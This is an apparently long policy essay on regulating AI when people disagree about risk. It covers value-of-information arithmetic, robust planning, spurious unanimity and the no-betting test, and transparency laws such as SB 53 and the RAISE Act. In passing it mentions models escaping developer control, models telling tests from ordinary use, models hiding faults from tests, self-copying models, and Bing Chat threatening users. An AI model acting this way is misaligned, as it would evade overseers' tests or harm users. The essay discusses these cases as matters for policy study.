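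The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used the method for its long-term plan. Climate models were of little help, because their projections for the region's winter precipitation ranged from a 19% fall to an 8% rise. Analysts tested the existing plan in 200 possible futures that varied in climate, social and economic conditions, costs, and how well the agency would carry out the plan. In 120 of them the plan was unacceptably expensive. It did especially badly if the climate became drier, imported water became harder to get, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. After considering eight additions, the agency decided to make the plan more flexible and to expand water recycling and storage early. This cut the number of high-cost futures from 120 to 25. Kalra and colleagues report that the analysis helped win over ratepayers who doubted climate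 change, but this calls for some caution because Lempert, one of those colleagues, helped develop the method.

A skeptic about climate change and someone alarmed by it could thus support the same recycling program, much as Sunstein's judges could support the same ruling. But Sunstein's judges leave their assumptions unspoken, whereas the agency's analysts put everyone's assumptions into the model and showed what followed from them. This openness largely answers the worry about withheld evidence. The agency's method also requires more agreement than Sunstein's, because participants have to accept the model and at least a list of goals, such as cheap and reliable water.

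The method also doesn't remove the need to judge probability, because people still have to ask at the end whether the futures in which a plan fails are likely enough to justify a different plan. A study board used a related method to choose rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. Some members wanted to judge likelihood only from climate models, and others only from historical records. Even the two best plans could fail in quite plausible climates, so the board recommended that managers keep adjusting whichever rules they adopted.

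For AI, the disagreement would probably begin earlier, over which futures to list. Water engineers have models of how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has a comparable model of how a loss of control would unfold. If the list includes human extinction, that future can dominate any comparison of regrets, and Ann will get a very strict law. If Ben persuades everyone that extinction is too speculative to include, he will get a lenient one. The participants would be arguing about probability again when they decided which futures were plausible enough to list.

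A legislature could still use a rougher version, without a computer. Drafters could ask how the 15-day reporting rule would work if AI advanced slowly, and how it would work if a model became far more capable within a month. Fifteen days might be ample in the slow case, but in the fast case a dangerous system could spread before anyone had to report it. The drafters might therefore add a 24-hour deadline for incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. Ben could accept the addition even if he didn't expect it to be needed, because the deadline would apply only to companies that had such an incident.

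## Why people with different risk estimates can value the same test

If Ben is right that the risk is low, a deadline that applies only after an incident places little burden on him. A test before every release takes work each time, even if no model ever fails it. Ann and Ben could still both want the test, for opposite reasons. Ben would release a model without special safeguards but add them after a bad result, while Ann would add them by default but could drop them after a good result.

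### How much a test is worth

The value of information, or how much better someone can expect to choose after seeing a test's result, has an exact formula. Let $H_i$ stand for the possible facts (say, that the model is dangerous or that it is safe), $E_k$ for the possible results of the test, and $u_{ij}$ for how good it is to choose act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. The value is then

$$V=\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{ij}\;-\;\max_j\sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

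The first part is the value of the best act for someone who has seen the test result, averaged over the possible results according to how likely each is. The second part is the value of the best act without the test. Both parts use the person's own probabilities, so two people can value the same test differently without either being mistaken.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses a Polish philosopher who wrote about such choices in 1931. One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take pictures only if the weather is fine. A forecast would help him if he would stay at home when it predicted rain. If he has promised to visit a cousin there and will go in any weather, the forecast is worth nothing to him.

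In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the value of information is never negative if the evidence is free. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything they know about it rather than just the fact that the champion jockey will ride it. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same result decades earlier in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage had done so in 1954.

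In the proof, someone who sees a result can always ignore it and act as they would have anyway, so they cannot expect looking to make them worse off. They will change course only if another act now looks better. In the formula, choosing the best act for each result has an expected value at least as high as choosing one act for all of them. The gain is zero if one act is best whatever the result, and otherwise it is positive. According to Good, the same reasoning applies to evidence people already have, because consulting a record is also an observation. A developer with unread test logs therefore has a reason to read them, if reading them takes almost no time or effort.

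The theorem assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility by their own probabilities, and that they update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Getting the evidence must take no money, time or effort, and it must not change how their acts turn out. A test that releases a dangerous model onto the internet fails this last condition. The person who sees the result must also be the one who acts on it, and in politics these are often different people.

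Philosophers have explored what happens without some of these assumptions. Good's proof covers evidence that a person learns for certain, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the general conclusion and examines what the proof presupposes. Wheeler describes the usual reply, that learning is not really free in any of the apparent exceptions. That reply does not cover people who can give only a range of probabilities, such as "somewhere between 1% and 20%". Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that under the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose, free evidence is not always worth having. Many people's beliefs about AI risk take this form, so the theorem provides weaker support for testing in their case than for someone with a definite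 estimate.

### One test, two reasons

Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm if its developer released it without safeguards. Safeguards would prevent all of that harm but have drawbacks equivalent to 10 units of harm, so they are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. Ben puts that chance at 2% and Ann at 30%. A test correctly identifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones.

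Out of 1,000 such models, Ben expects 20 to be dangerous. The test would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 15.5% chance (18 in 116) of being dangerous, which is enough for Ben to add safeguards. Safeguards on the 116 flagged models would cost 1,160, and the two dangerous models the test missed would cause 200 units of harm, for an average loss of 1.36 per model. Without the test he would expect to lose 2 per model, so the test is worth 0.64 to him. The same calculation gives a value of 3.6 for Ann.

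| | Ben | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the test | 2% | 30% |
| Choice without the test | No safeguards, expected cost 2 | Safeguards, cost 10 |
| After a bad result | 15.5%, adds safeguards | 79%, keeps safeguards |
| After a good result | 0.2%, still no safeguards | 4.5%, drops safeguards |
| Expected cost with the test | 1.36 | 6.4 |
| Value of the test | 0.64 | 3.6 |

Before the test, Ann and Ben disagree about what to do. Afterwards they agree, whatever the result, because their estimates of the probability of danger are either both above 10% or both below it. This is true even though a bad result moves their estimates further apart.

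The test has value for anyone whose estimate is between about 1.2% and 50%. For a person with estimate $p$, the value is $82p-1$ if $p$ is below 10% and $9-18p$ if it is above. It peaks at 7.2 for someone at exactly 10%, who is undecided about adding safeguards. Below 1.2%, even a bad result would not raise the estimate to 10%, and above 50%, even a good result would not lower it to 10%. Nate Soares, who thinks the most likely outcome is that AI kills everyone, would probably be above 50% for a sufficiently capable model.

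### If the test misses half the dangerous models

Now suppose the test catches only 50% of dangerous models but still flags 10% of safe ones. A bad result would raise Ben's estimate to 9.3%, just below the level at which he would add safeguards. A good result would lower Ann's estimate only to 19%, so she would keep her safeguards. The test is therefore worthless to both of them. It is useful only to people whose initial estimates are between about 2.2% and 16.7%, so people with moderate estimates might still support it when Ann and Ben no longer do.

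Real tests could lose accuracy in this way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can distinguish tests from ordinary use well above chance. But a model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) points out.

People who agree on testing in principle may therefore need to agree on how accurate a test has to be. Ben and Ann also differ in which kind of error matters more to them. Ben needs false alarms to be rare, because otherwise he would learn little from a bad result. If false alarms on the weaker test fell from 10% to 5%, a bad result would raise his estimate to about 17%, and he would support the test again. Ann's estimate after a good result would still be about 18%, so she needs a test that seldom misses a dangerous model.

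### What each expects the other to learn

Ann and Ben may also support testing because each hopes it will change the other's mind. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under certain conditions, Ann should expect the evidence, on average, to move Ben's estimate toward her current one, and Ben should expect it to move hers toward his. Neither can expect it to move their own estimate in a particular direction, since anyone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried.

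Ben thinks the original test has an 11.6% chance of a bad result, which would raise Ann's estimate to 79%, and an 88.4% chance of a good result, which would lower it to 4.5%. He therefore expects her estimate to fall from 30% to about 13% on average. Ann puts the chance of a bad result at 34% and expects Ben's estimate to rise from 2% to about 5% on average. Each expects the other's estimate to move toward their own, but not past it. They would expect more movement from a more informative test. Ben would expect the weaker test to lower Ann's estimate only to about 25% on average, and a perfect test to lower it to 2%, his own estimate.

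Both also expect the test to shrink their disagreement, which starts at 28 percentage points. Ben expects an average gap of 11 points after the test, and Ann expects 25. A good result would reduce the gap to about 4 points, but a bad result would widen it to 64, as happened with the test for self-copying models.

Kartik and colleagues show that the result always holds if there are only two possibilities, such as "dangerous" and "safe". With more than two, one person must give relatively more weight than the other to the worse outcome in every pair, and a more alarming test result must always point toward worse outcomes. Disagreements about AI do not always fit this pattern. One person might expect AI either to do little damage or to kill everyone, while another expects a long series of moderate accidents. Neither is simply more worried than the other, and the evidence might not move them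 toward each other in the way they expect. People must also agree on how accurate the test is, which can become harder once they know the result.

The theorem helps explain why it may be easy to build a coalition for testing. Each side expects the results to support its own view, but they can't both be right. If developers tested 100 comparable models, Ben would expect about 12 to fail and Ann about 34. If both had accepted the test beforehand, a count close to one person's figure would be hard for the other person to dismiss.

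Kartik and colleagues also apply their theorem to companies that can choose whether to have a product tested. The company knows more about its product than buyers do, and the test costs money. Companies with better products volunteer, so buyers think well of any company that does. The weakest volunteer benefits from this and expects an accurate test to lower buyers' opinion of it, so fewer companies volunteer as the test becomes more accurate. In the simplest version of the model, this is good for everyone, because the test only affects who gets the money and companies save the cost of testing. Fewer volunteers would be bad if the results were needed to prevent accidents, which is an argument for making AI tests compulsory as they improve.

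### When somebody else decides

The value of the test to Ann or Ben depends heavily on who decides whether a model needs safeguards. If Ben decides and there is no test, he will release the model without safeguards, and Ann expects a loss of 30. With the original test, he would add safeguards after a bad result, and her expected loss would fall to 6.4. The test is worth 23.6 to her in this case, compared with 3.6 if she made the decision herself. If Ann decides, the test is worth 8.64 to Ben, because it could lead her to drop safeguards that he considers wasteful.

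Even people outside the range of 1.2% to 50% can want a test on these terms. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 60% would learn nothing useful from it, but if Ben were in charge, the test would reduce that person's expected loss from 60 to 11.8. Soares could support testing to persuade legislators, without expecting it to change his own mind. Such support might not pass Rawls's power-shift test, because if people like Soares won control of the decision, they would add the safeguards and no longer need the evidence.

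Free evidence can also leave someone worse off when another person makes the decision. Suppose legislators would ban the model after a bad result, causing a loss of 50, but would do nothing without a test. Ben expects a loss of 2 without the test and 6 with it, mostly because of bans on safe models, so he could reasonably oppose the test even if it were free. Ann could object to the weaker test for a similar reason. A regulator who puts the chance of danger at 12% would require safeguards without a test but drop them after a good result. Ann would then expect a loss of 17.2, compared with 10 without the test, because the regulator would trust the test more than she does.

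An "if-then" commitment, which states in advance what will follow from each result, could help with both problems. If the law required safeguards after a bad result and nothing more, Ben would have less to fear from a false alarm. Ann might insist that safeguards stay in place until a test met a stated standard of accuracy. But to protect Ben completely, the commitment would have to bind future legislators, and an ordinary law cannot do that.

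### The argument over evidence-based policy

AI researchers disagree over the choice between requiring evidence and acting on it. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. California's governor had given a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 that year, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

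Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting for evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

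"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 "evidence-seeking" policies, none of which requires officials to decide first which risk matters most. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, have outsiders assess them too, and report on how people use the systems after release. They would also document their security measures, their computing power and any procedures for shutting a system down. The public could read redacted versions of the documents, and courts could compare a developer's practices with those of its competitors.

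The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the article by Bommasani and his co-authors also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. They object that it did not say how regulators should bring these about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later recommended "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is so limited. Ben, in the example, combines both views. He would want strong evidence before paying for safeguards, so he needs a test that could provide it.

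Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, but the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents might help someone suing them. If developers publish only what reflects well on them, the absence of bad news is weak evidence of safety. A rational reader could allow for this selective publishing, but would still know less than if the developers had published everything.

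Past success is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The *Challenger* space shuttle had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 69% chance of nine successes in a row. Someone undecided between that estimate and no risk at all should therefore have become only slightly more confident that there was no risk. The same would be true after nine AI models had caused no catastrophe, and that record alone would not show whether the risk is 1 in 25 or far smaller.

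Requiring tests will not remove every bias, because some harms are easier to measure than others. Casper and colleagues note that developers can train a language model not to insult a group and still find prejudice in the associations it makes. A law that required only tests for weapons and cyberattacks would produce little evidence about discrimination. People worried about present harms might support testing in general and then find that nobody had tested for those harms.

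### What testing costs

Good's theorem does not justify a test that costs more than it is worth. Raising the price narrows the range of estimates for which the test is worth buying at both ends, so the people with the most settled opinions stop supporting it first. If the original test cost 1 unit, only people with estimates between about 2.4% and 44% would find it worth buying, so Ann would still support it but Ben would not.

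Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their 15 policies would burden developers by arguing that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for large companies and for documents they would write anyway. It is less persuasive for a long outside assessment of every model, or for a smaller company covered by a badly chosen threshold. Casper and colleagues consider a little unnecessary paperwork negligible compared with the risks to society, but Ben would disagree if he thought those risks were tiny.

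They also consider the objection that evidence-seeking rules lead to stricter ones later. They answer that any stricter rules would come from policymakers persuaded by the evidence, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information. This is a strong reply to someone who wants to keep the public ignorant, but it does not fully answer Ben, who may want everyone to have the information and still expect legislators to ban too much after a false alarm.

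### What happens while people wait

The harm from delay can far outweigh the expense of the test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Suppose the test takes a year to develop, and in that year a company releases one model of the same kind. Without safeguards, Ann expects a loss of 30 from that release, 20 more than the safeguards would have cost. The test is worth only 3.6 to her, so she would be foolish to wait for it without safeguards. If the company has to use safeguards, Ben expects them to cost 10 and prevent a loss of only 2. The difference of 8 is more than twelve times what the test is worth to him. They agree on the test but disagree about whether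 to require safeguards until it is ready, and both have more at stake in that disagreement than in the test.

Casper and colleagues fear that industries will exploit calls for more evidence to stall regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Companies and their allies made similar demands in debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. This history is a reason to distrust a company that asks for more research but resists the rules that would produce it. It does not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. One simple way to check is to ask what result would change the person's mind.

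### Results that change no decision

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The developers acted without proof of danger, like Ben after a bad result, when he still thinks the model is probably safe but no longer thinks it is safe enough to release without extra safeguards.

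A test result is worth nothing if nobody can act on it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove this for a firm that evaluates an AI agent but either cannot repair it or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. The evaluation then costs money and prevents no failures, however accurate it is. They conclude that firms can't judge an evaluation budget separately from a repair budget.

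Zhang and Esposito's own data come from an AI agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Between late March and late August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. The production code's log shows only three changes to the agent's behavior, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Reviewers' findings therefore led to no logged change in the live interviews for about three months, although the firm may have adjusted settings that the log did not cover. The agent became more reliable over the period, but Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the evaluations caused this, because they had no unevaluated agent for comparison.

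They also found that the evidence went out of date, because the agent's reliability changed between the logged updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest difference they had measured between versions. The five-week estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden changes in one product. Still, a pass before release could lose much of its value if the developer kept changing the model and nobody retested it.

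A government that requires tests therefore has to decide who will be able to act on the results and how soon. Publishing the results may be enough if customers can refuse to buy a model or insurers can refuse to cover it. Publication would do little about a model that a company uses only internally, since the company may be the only one able to respond.

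## When unanimous support rests on beliefs that cannot all be true

Ann and Ben both want the test, although they disagree about the risk. The Pareto principle from economics seems to settle such cases, because it requires society to prefer one option to another if every member does. In a stronger version, one person's preference is enough as long as nobody prefers the other option. The principle is hard to reject because it is hard to see on whose behalf a government would refuse what everyone wants.

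### Mongin's objection

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle treats agreement the same whether people prefer an option for the same reasons or for different ones. He calls agreement for different reasons "spurious unanimity". Economists mostly use the term for his central case, in which people's differences in belief and in values cancel out, so they prefer the same option.

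Suppose everyone in a society wants a certain bridge. Mongin argues that a policymaker needs more reason to build it than the fact that people want it. They may want it only as a matter of taste, or they may not have thought about how it would redirect trade. A policymaker who wants to respect the citizens' judgment, and not substitute another, must therefore look at their reasons. If those reasons conflict, the policymaker cannot adopt them all. Mongin assumes that the citizens are rational and can defend their preferences, so the problem does not come from confusion.

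Mongin's objection directly challenges Sunstein, who values agreement because it does not need shared reasons. But reasons can differ without conflicting. Supporters of an endangered species law might care about nature, ecosystems or medicines, and a policymaker could accept all three reasons as true. The objection is much stronger when one supporter's reason can be true only if another's is false.

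### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give an example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, although either can back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. If a gentleman believes his probability of winning is $p$, his expected value from fighting is $p-5(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 5/6. Since both want to fight, each must believe his probability of winning is above 5/6. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot both be right.

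The Pareto principle implies that society should prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues would apply the principle only where everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. They prove that if a society follows this restricted version, its values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that when people's beliefs differ, a society that follows the unrestricted principle and respects every unanimous preference can choose as consistently as a rational individual only by following one person and ignoring the rest. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for societies that can treat their members' beliefs more flexibly.

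### A rule that slows the industry or speeds it up

Members of a coalition on AI policy can also want opposite things. Suppose a legislature is considering mandatory testing, which will either slow the AI industry by delaying releases or speed up adoption by reassuring customers. One group wants the industry to slow down, and the other wants AI to spread. The table compares the rule with having no rule, which both groups value at 0.

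| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Value if testing slows the industry | +10 | −10 |
| Value if testing speeds adoption | −5 | +5 |
| Chance it gives to slowing | 80% | 10% |
| Expected value of the rule | +7 | +3.5 |
| Gains if the true chance of slowing is | above one-third | below one-third |

Both groups support the rule because each expects to gain from it. The first expects to gain 7 (80% of 10 minus 20% of 5), and the second 3.5 (90% of 5 minus 10% of 10). In effect, they are betting against each other on the pace of the industry, and one group will win exactly what the other loses. If they agreed on the probabilities, they could not both expect to gain.

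Now suppose testing also leaves each group 1 unit worse off. The groups would then expect net gains of 6 and 2.5 units, so both would still support it, although together they are certain to lose 2. If a unit matters equally to both groups, a government that gave them equal weight would have to reject a rule that both want. The impossibility theorems generalize this conflict.

Supporters are especially likely to expect conflicting outcomes when they agree on a procedure or a vague phrase. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), voters with opposed views on an amendment all accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Supporters of a "reasonable care" clause may similarly each expect judges to read it their way. A 15-day reporting deadline carries less of this risk because its supporters have less to predict.

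### The no-betting test

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a way to detect such bets. A change from $g$ to $f$ passes their no-betting test if everyone it affects prefers $f$ by their own beliefs, and if there is also at least one probability $p_0$ at which all of them would gain:

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,\bigl[u_i(f(s))-u_i(g(s))\bigr]>0 \quad\text{for every affected person } i$$

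In this formula, $s$ stands for the possible states of the world and $u_i$ for how person $i$ values the outcome in each one. Nobody has to believe $p_0$.

If two people swap an apple for a banana because they like different fruit, both gain and neither has made a mistake. Two traders who bet a dollar each on next year's oil price also both expect to gain, but they would not both want the bet if they agreed on the odds. The test excludes the bet but allows some deals between people who disagree. For example, an entrepreneur thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, and an investor who thinks the chance is 30% puts up $1 million for half the profit. This deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on 90%.

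The slowing-or-speeding rule fails. Ann and Ben's test passes, because both would gain at any shared estimate between about 1.2% and 50%.

Gilboa and colleagues also show how to apply the test without knowing anyone's beliefs. A change passes if, for any choice of weights on the people affected, their weighted gains add up to a positive total in at least one possible state. With equal weights, the gains from the slowing-or-speeding rule add up to zero whether the industry slows or speeds up, so the rule fails. This method is useful in politics, where people may exaggerate their forecasts, though they may also misstate what they want.

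The test is easy to pass. Suppose mandatory testing also prevents accidents, which is worth 3 to each group whether or not the industry slows. The first group's result becomes +13 if the industry slows and −2 if it doesn't, while the second's becomes −7 and +8. Both groups would now expect to gain if the chance of slowing were anywhere between about 13% and 53%, so the rule passes. Any shared benefit would be enough, although a tiny one would leave only a narrow range of probabilities around one-third. A pass therefore means more when the range is wide and includes estimates that people actually hold.

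*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) discusses a stricter test, under which everyone must expect to gain whichever person's beliefs are used. The rule fails this test even with the accident benefit, because the second group would expect to lose 4 if it used the first group's figure of 80%. Ann and Ben pass because 2% and 30% both lie within their range.

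Gayer and colleagues illustrate the stricter test with a father whose daughter is about to make a trade. He tells her that if her beliefs are right, she should have warned her partner to stay away. In the original slowing-or-speeding example, the first group expects the rule to leave the second group worse off by 7. If it says nothing in order to keep that group's votes, it is taking advantage of what it believes is that group's mistake. This is quite different from the silence of Sunstein's judges, who stay quiet out of respect.

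A deal can also pass the no-betting test because of an outcome nobody expects. Gilboa and colleagues describe two investors who are each certain of a different outcome, and each would lose if the other were right. Their joint investment passes only because both would profit in a third outcome that neither thinks possible. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong would avoid this by considering only averages of the beliefs people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues answer that when people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and perhaps all of them are. That is a fair point about AI forecasts, but without some restriction, an advocate could get almost any popular rule past the test by describing a future in which it helps everyone.

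### The common-taste condition

Another way to exclude duels is to look at what people want. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, would require society to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone values the possible outcomes in the same way, including how much better one outcome is than another. Under this common-taste condition, society need not adopt the slowing-or-speeding rule, because the groups' values are opposed. The condition does support Ann and Ben's test, because they agree on the value of the harm and of the safeguards, and both prefer testing, no matter which of them would otherwise decide.

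Danan and colleagues also consider people who can give only a range of probabilities and who firmly prefer a policy only if it is better throughout that range. In their example, the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of global warming under a certain policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. To respect every firm preference the two share, the European Commission could use only probabilities between 40% and 50%. If the ranges did not overlap, for example because the French range stopped at 30%, the Commission would have to ignore one of the governments. The common-taste condition would still work in that case, and it lets the Commission use any probabilities between 10% and 60%. But a wider range settles fewer choices.

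Even people who accept the same range of probabilities can be betting against each other. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians considering a reform whose results depend on international events. Both put the chance of one such event between 20% and 80%. If it happens, the first politician gains 30 and the second loses 70; if it does not, the results are reversed. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the first would expect to gain 10 if the chance were 80%, and the second would expect to gain 10 if it were 20%. Yet together they would lose 40 whether or not the event happens. Similarly, two legislators who both say that AI risk is "somewhere between 1% and 20%" could agree that they cannot rule out a policy while relying on opposite ends of that range.

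To avoid this, Kurata and Nakamura respect shared reluctance only when people also share values. They then prove that a government may not discard any combination of its advisers' estimates. If one adviser says 60% to 80% and another says 20% to 30%, Danan and colleagues would let the government rely on 80% alone, but Kurata and Nakamura would require it to also consider at least one probability between 30% and 60%. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), studies withheld judgment when the probabilities are known.

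The no-betting test assumes that everyone has precise probabilities. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that it may be too narrow for people who think in ranges of probabilities.

### Shared aims and conflicting facts

Many people who disagree about AI risk want much the same outcomes. If they value those outcomes identically and each prefers a policy given their own beliefs, the policy passes the no-betting test, because any one person's beliefs can serve as the shared probability. The policy also satisfies the common-taste condition.

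In *Disagreement Aversion* (2022), Bommier, Fabre and colleagues think unanimity can still be spurious in these cases. In their example, a chief executive consults two experts about a project that could gain 10, break even or lose 10. One expert is certain it will break even, and the other thinks it is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10. Both therefore expect zero on average and consider the project no better or worse than doing nothing. But the first expert might be right that the project cannot make a profit, and the second might be right that it could easily make a loss. Bommier and colleagues conclude that a cautious executive may reasonably do nothing.

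They would still have the executive follow the experts if every expert thought one option had at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching each level of success. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) discusses a problem that can remain even then, called "complementary ignorance", a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. It arises when people agree only because each lacks information that another has.

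Suppose two officials with the same aims are considering a testing rule that is worth 10 if it works and −4 if it does not. It could work either by catching faults or by making developers more careful. The first official has confidential evidence that developers will not become more careful, but thinks there is a 60% chance that tests will catch faults. The second has evidence that models can hide their faults from tests, but thinks there is a 60% chance that developers will become more careful. Each expects a gain of 4.4. If both pieces of evidence are sound, the rule cannot work either way and will lose 4.

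| Criterion | Slowing-or-speeding rule | Ann and Ben's test | The officials' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto principle | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Pareto principle only where people agree on the probabilities of outcomes | No verdict | No verdict | Adopt |
| No-betting test | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone gains by each person's beliefs | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Common-taste condition | No verdict | Adopt | Adopt |
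| Mongin's demand for shared reasons | Not compelling | Not compelling | Not compelling |

Only Mongin's demand gives a reason to doubt the officials' agreement. But it is too strict, because it also discounts the agreement between Ann and Ben, who would each still want the test after adopting the other's estimate. The other criteria are better at detecting bets, but the officials cannot use them to find out what they would learn by comparing their evidence.

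Pivato and Tchouante recommend deciding what society should believe separately from how it should weigh people's interests. The first question is about evidence and the second about ethics, so they see no reason why a single theorem should answer both. On this view, a panel of scientists could estimate how likely testing is to slow the AI industry, but would have no special authority to decide whether slower progress is desirable.

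### Consent and legitimacy

A democrat could reply that a law need not benefit everyone, because the people who voted for it have consented to it. Mongin largely accepts this. He imagines voters unanimously electing a president whom some of them supported only for strategic reasons and would not have chosen freely. The Pareto principle does not apply, because the voters did not all prefer the winner, but the election is still legitimate. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for the idea that political authority comes from the people, but not one serious enough to call that idea into question. Gilboa and colleagues similarly say only that the gentlemen's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

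This reply is convincing but limited. If a legislature properly passes the slowing-or-speeding rule, companies have to obey it, just as they have to obey a law passed by a narrow majority. But its supporters cannot cite the breadth of their coalition as evidence that everyone will benefit. To make that claim, they would need to show that both groups could gain if the same plausible probability applied to both. Consent also counts for less if one group obtained it by hiding a forecast that would have changed the other's vote.

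Unanimous support for doing nothing can be just as spurious as unanimous support for a law, so failing the no-betting test is not a reason to have no rule. Suppose the first group gave slowing a 20% chance and the second gave it 60%. The first would expect to lose 2 and the second 4, so both would oppose the rule, yet there is no probability they could share at which both would expect to lose. Two people can decline to trade, but a legislature has to leave everyone with the same rule or the same lack of one. It must therefore judge how likely testing is to slow the industry and how much weight to give each group's interests.

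Drafters can sometimes remove the bet from a law. For example, they could limit each test to 30 days, which would make a large slowdown much less likely. The second group would like the rule better, but the first would probably withdraw its support unless it also valued what the tests might find.

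## Transparency rules and incident reporting

California, New York and the European Union have all written transparency and incident reporting into law, and each had to settle details on which supporters' reasons differ. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

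### Why different people want disclosure

People who fear a catastrophe and people who expect slower progress can both want disclosure. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need disclosure to track and respond to catastrophic risks, while Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future rules without halting the technology's development.

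Others want disclosure partly because it would make the government more predictable. Bailey's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Officials never gave a public reason, and anonymous sources blamed a flaw that also existed in weaker models available since October 2025. Bailey wants standardized system cards, independent audits, security agency access to new models before release, and a response fixed in advance for each level of risk. A company could welcome such rules without believing that its models are dangerous, because it would know what to expect from the government.

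### Who must publish what

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (models with "systemic risk") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than $10^{26}$ operations in training | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $10^{25}$ creates a presumption |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
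| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while the maximum in California would be $1 million per violation. People who rely on disclosure to prevent a catastrophe will think California's maximum is far too low, but those who mainly want a public record may think bad publicity is enough.

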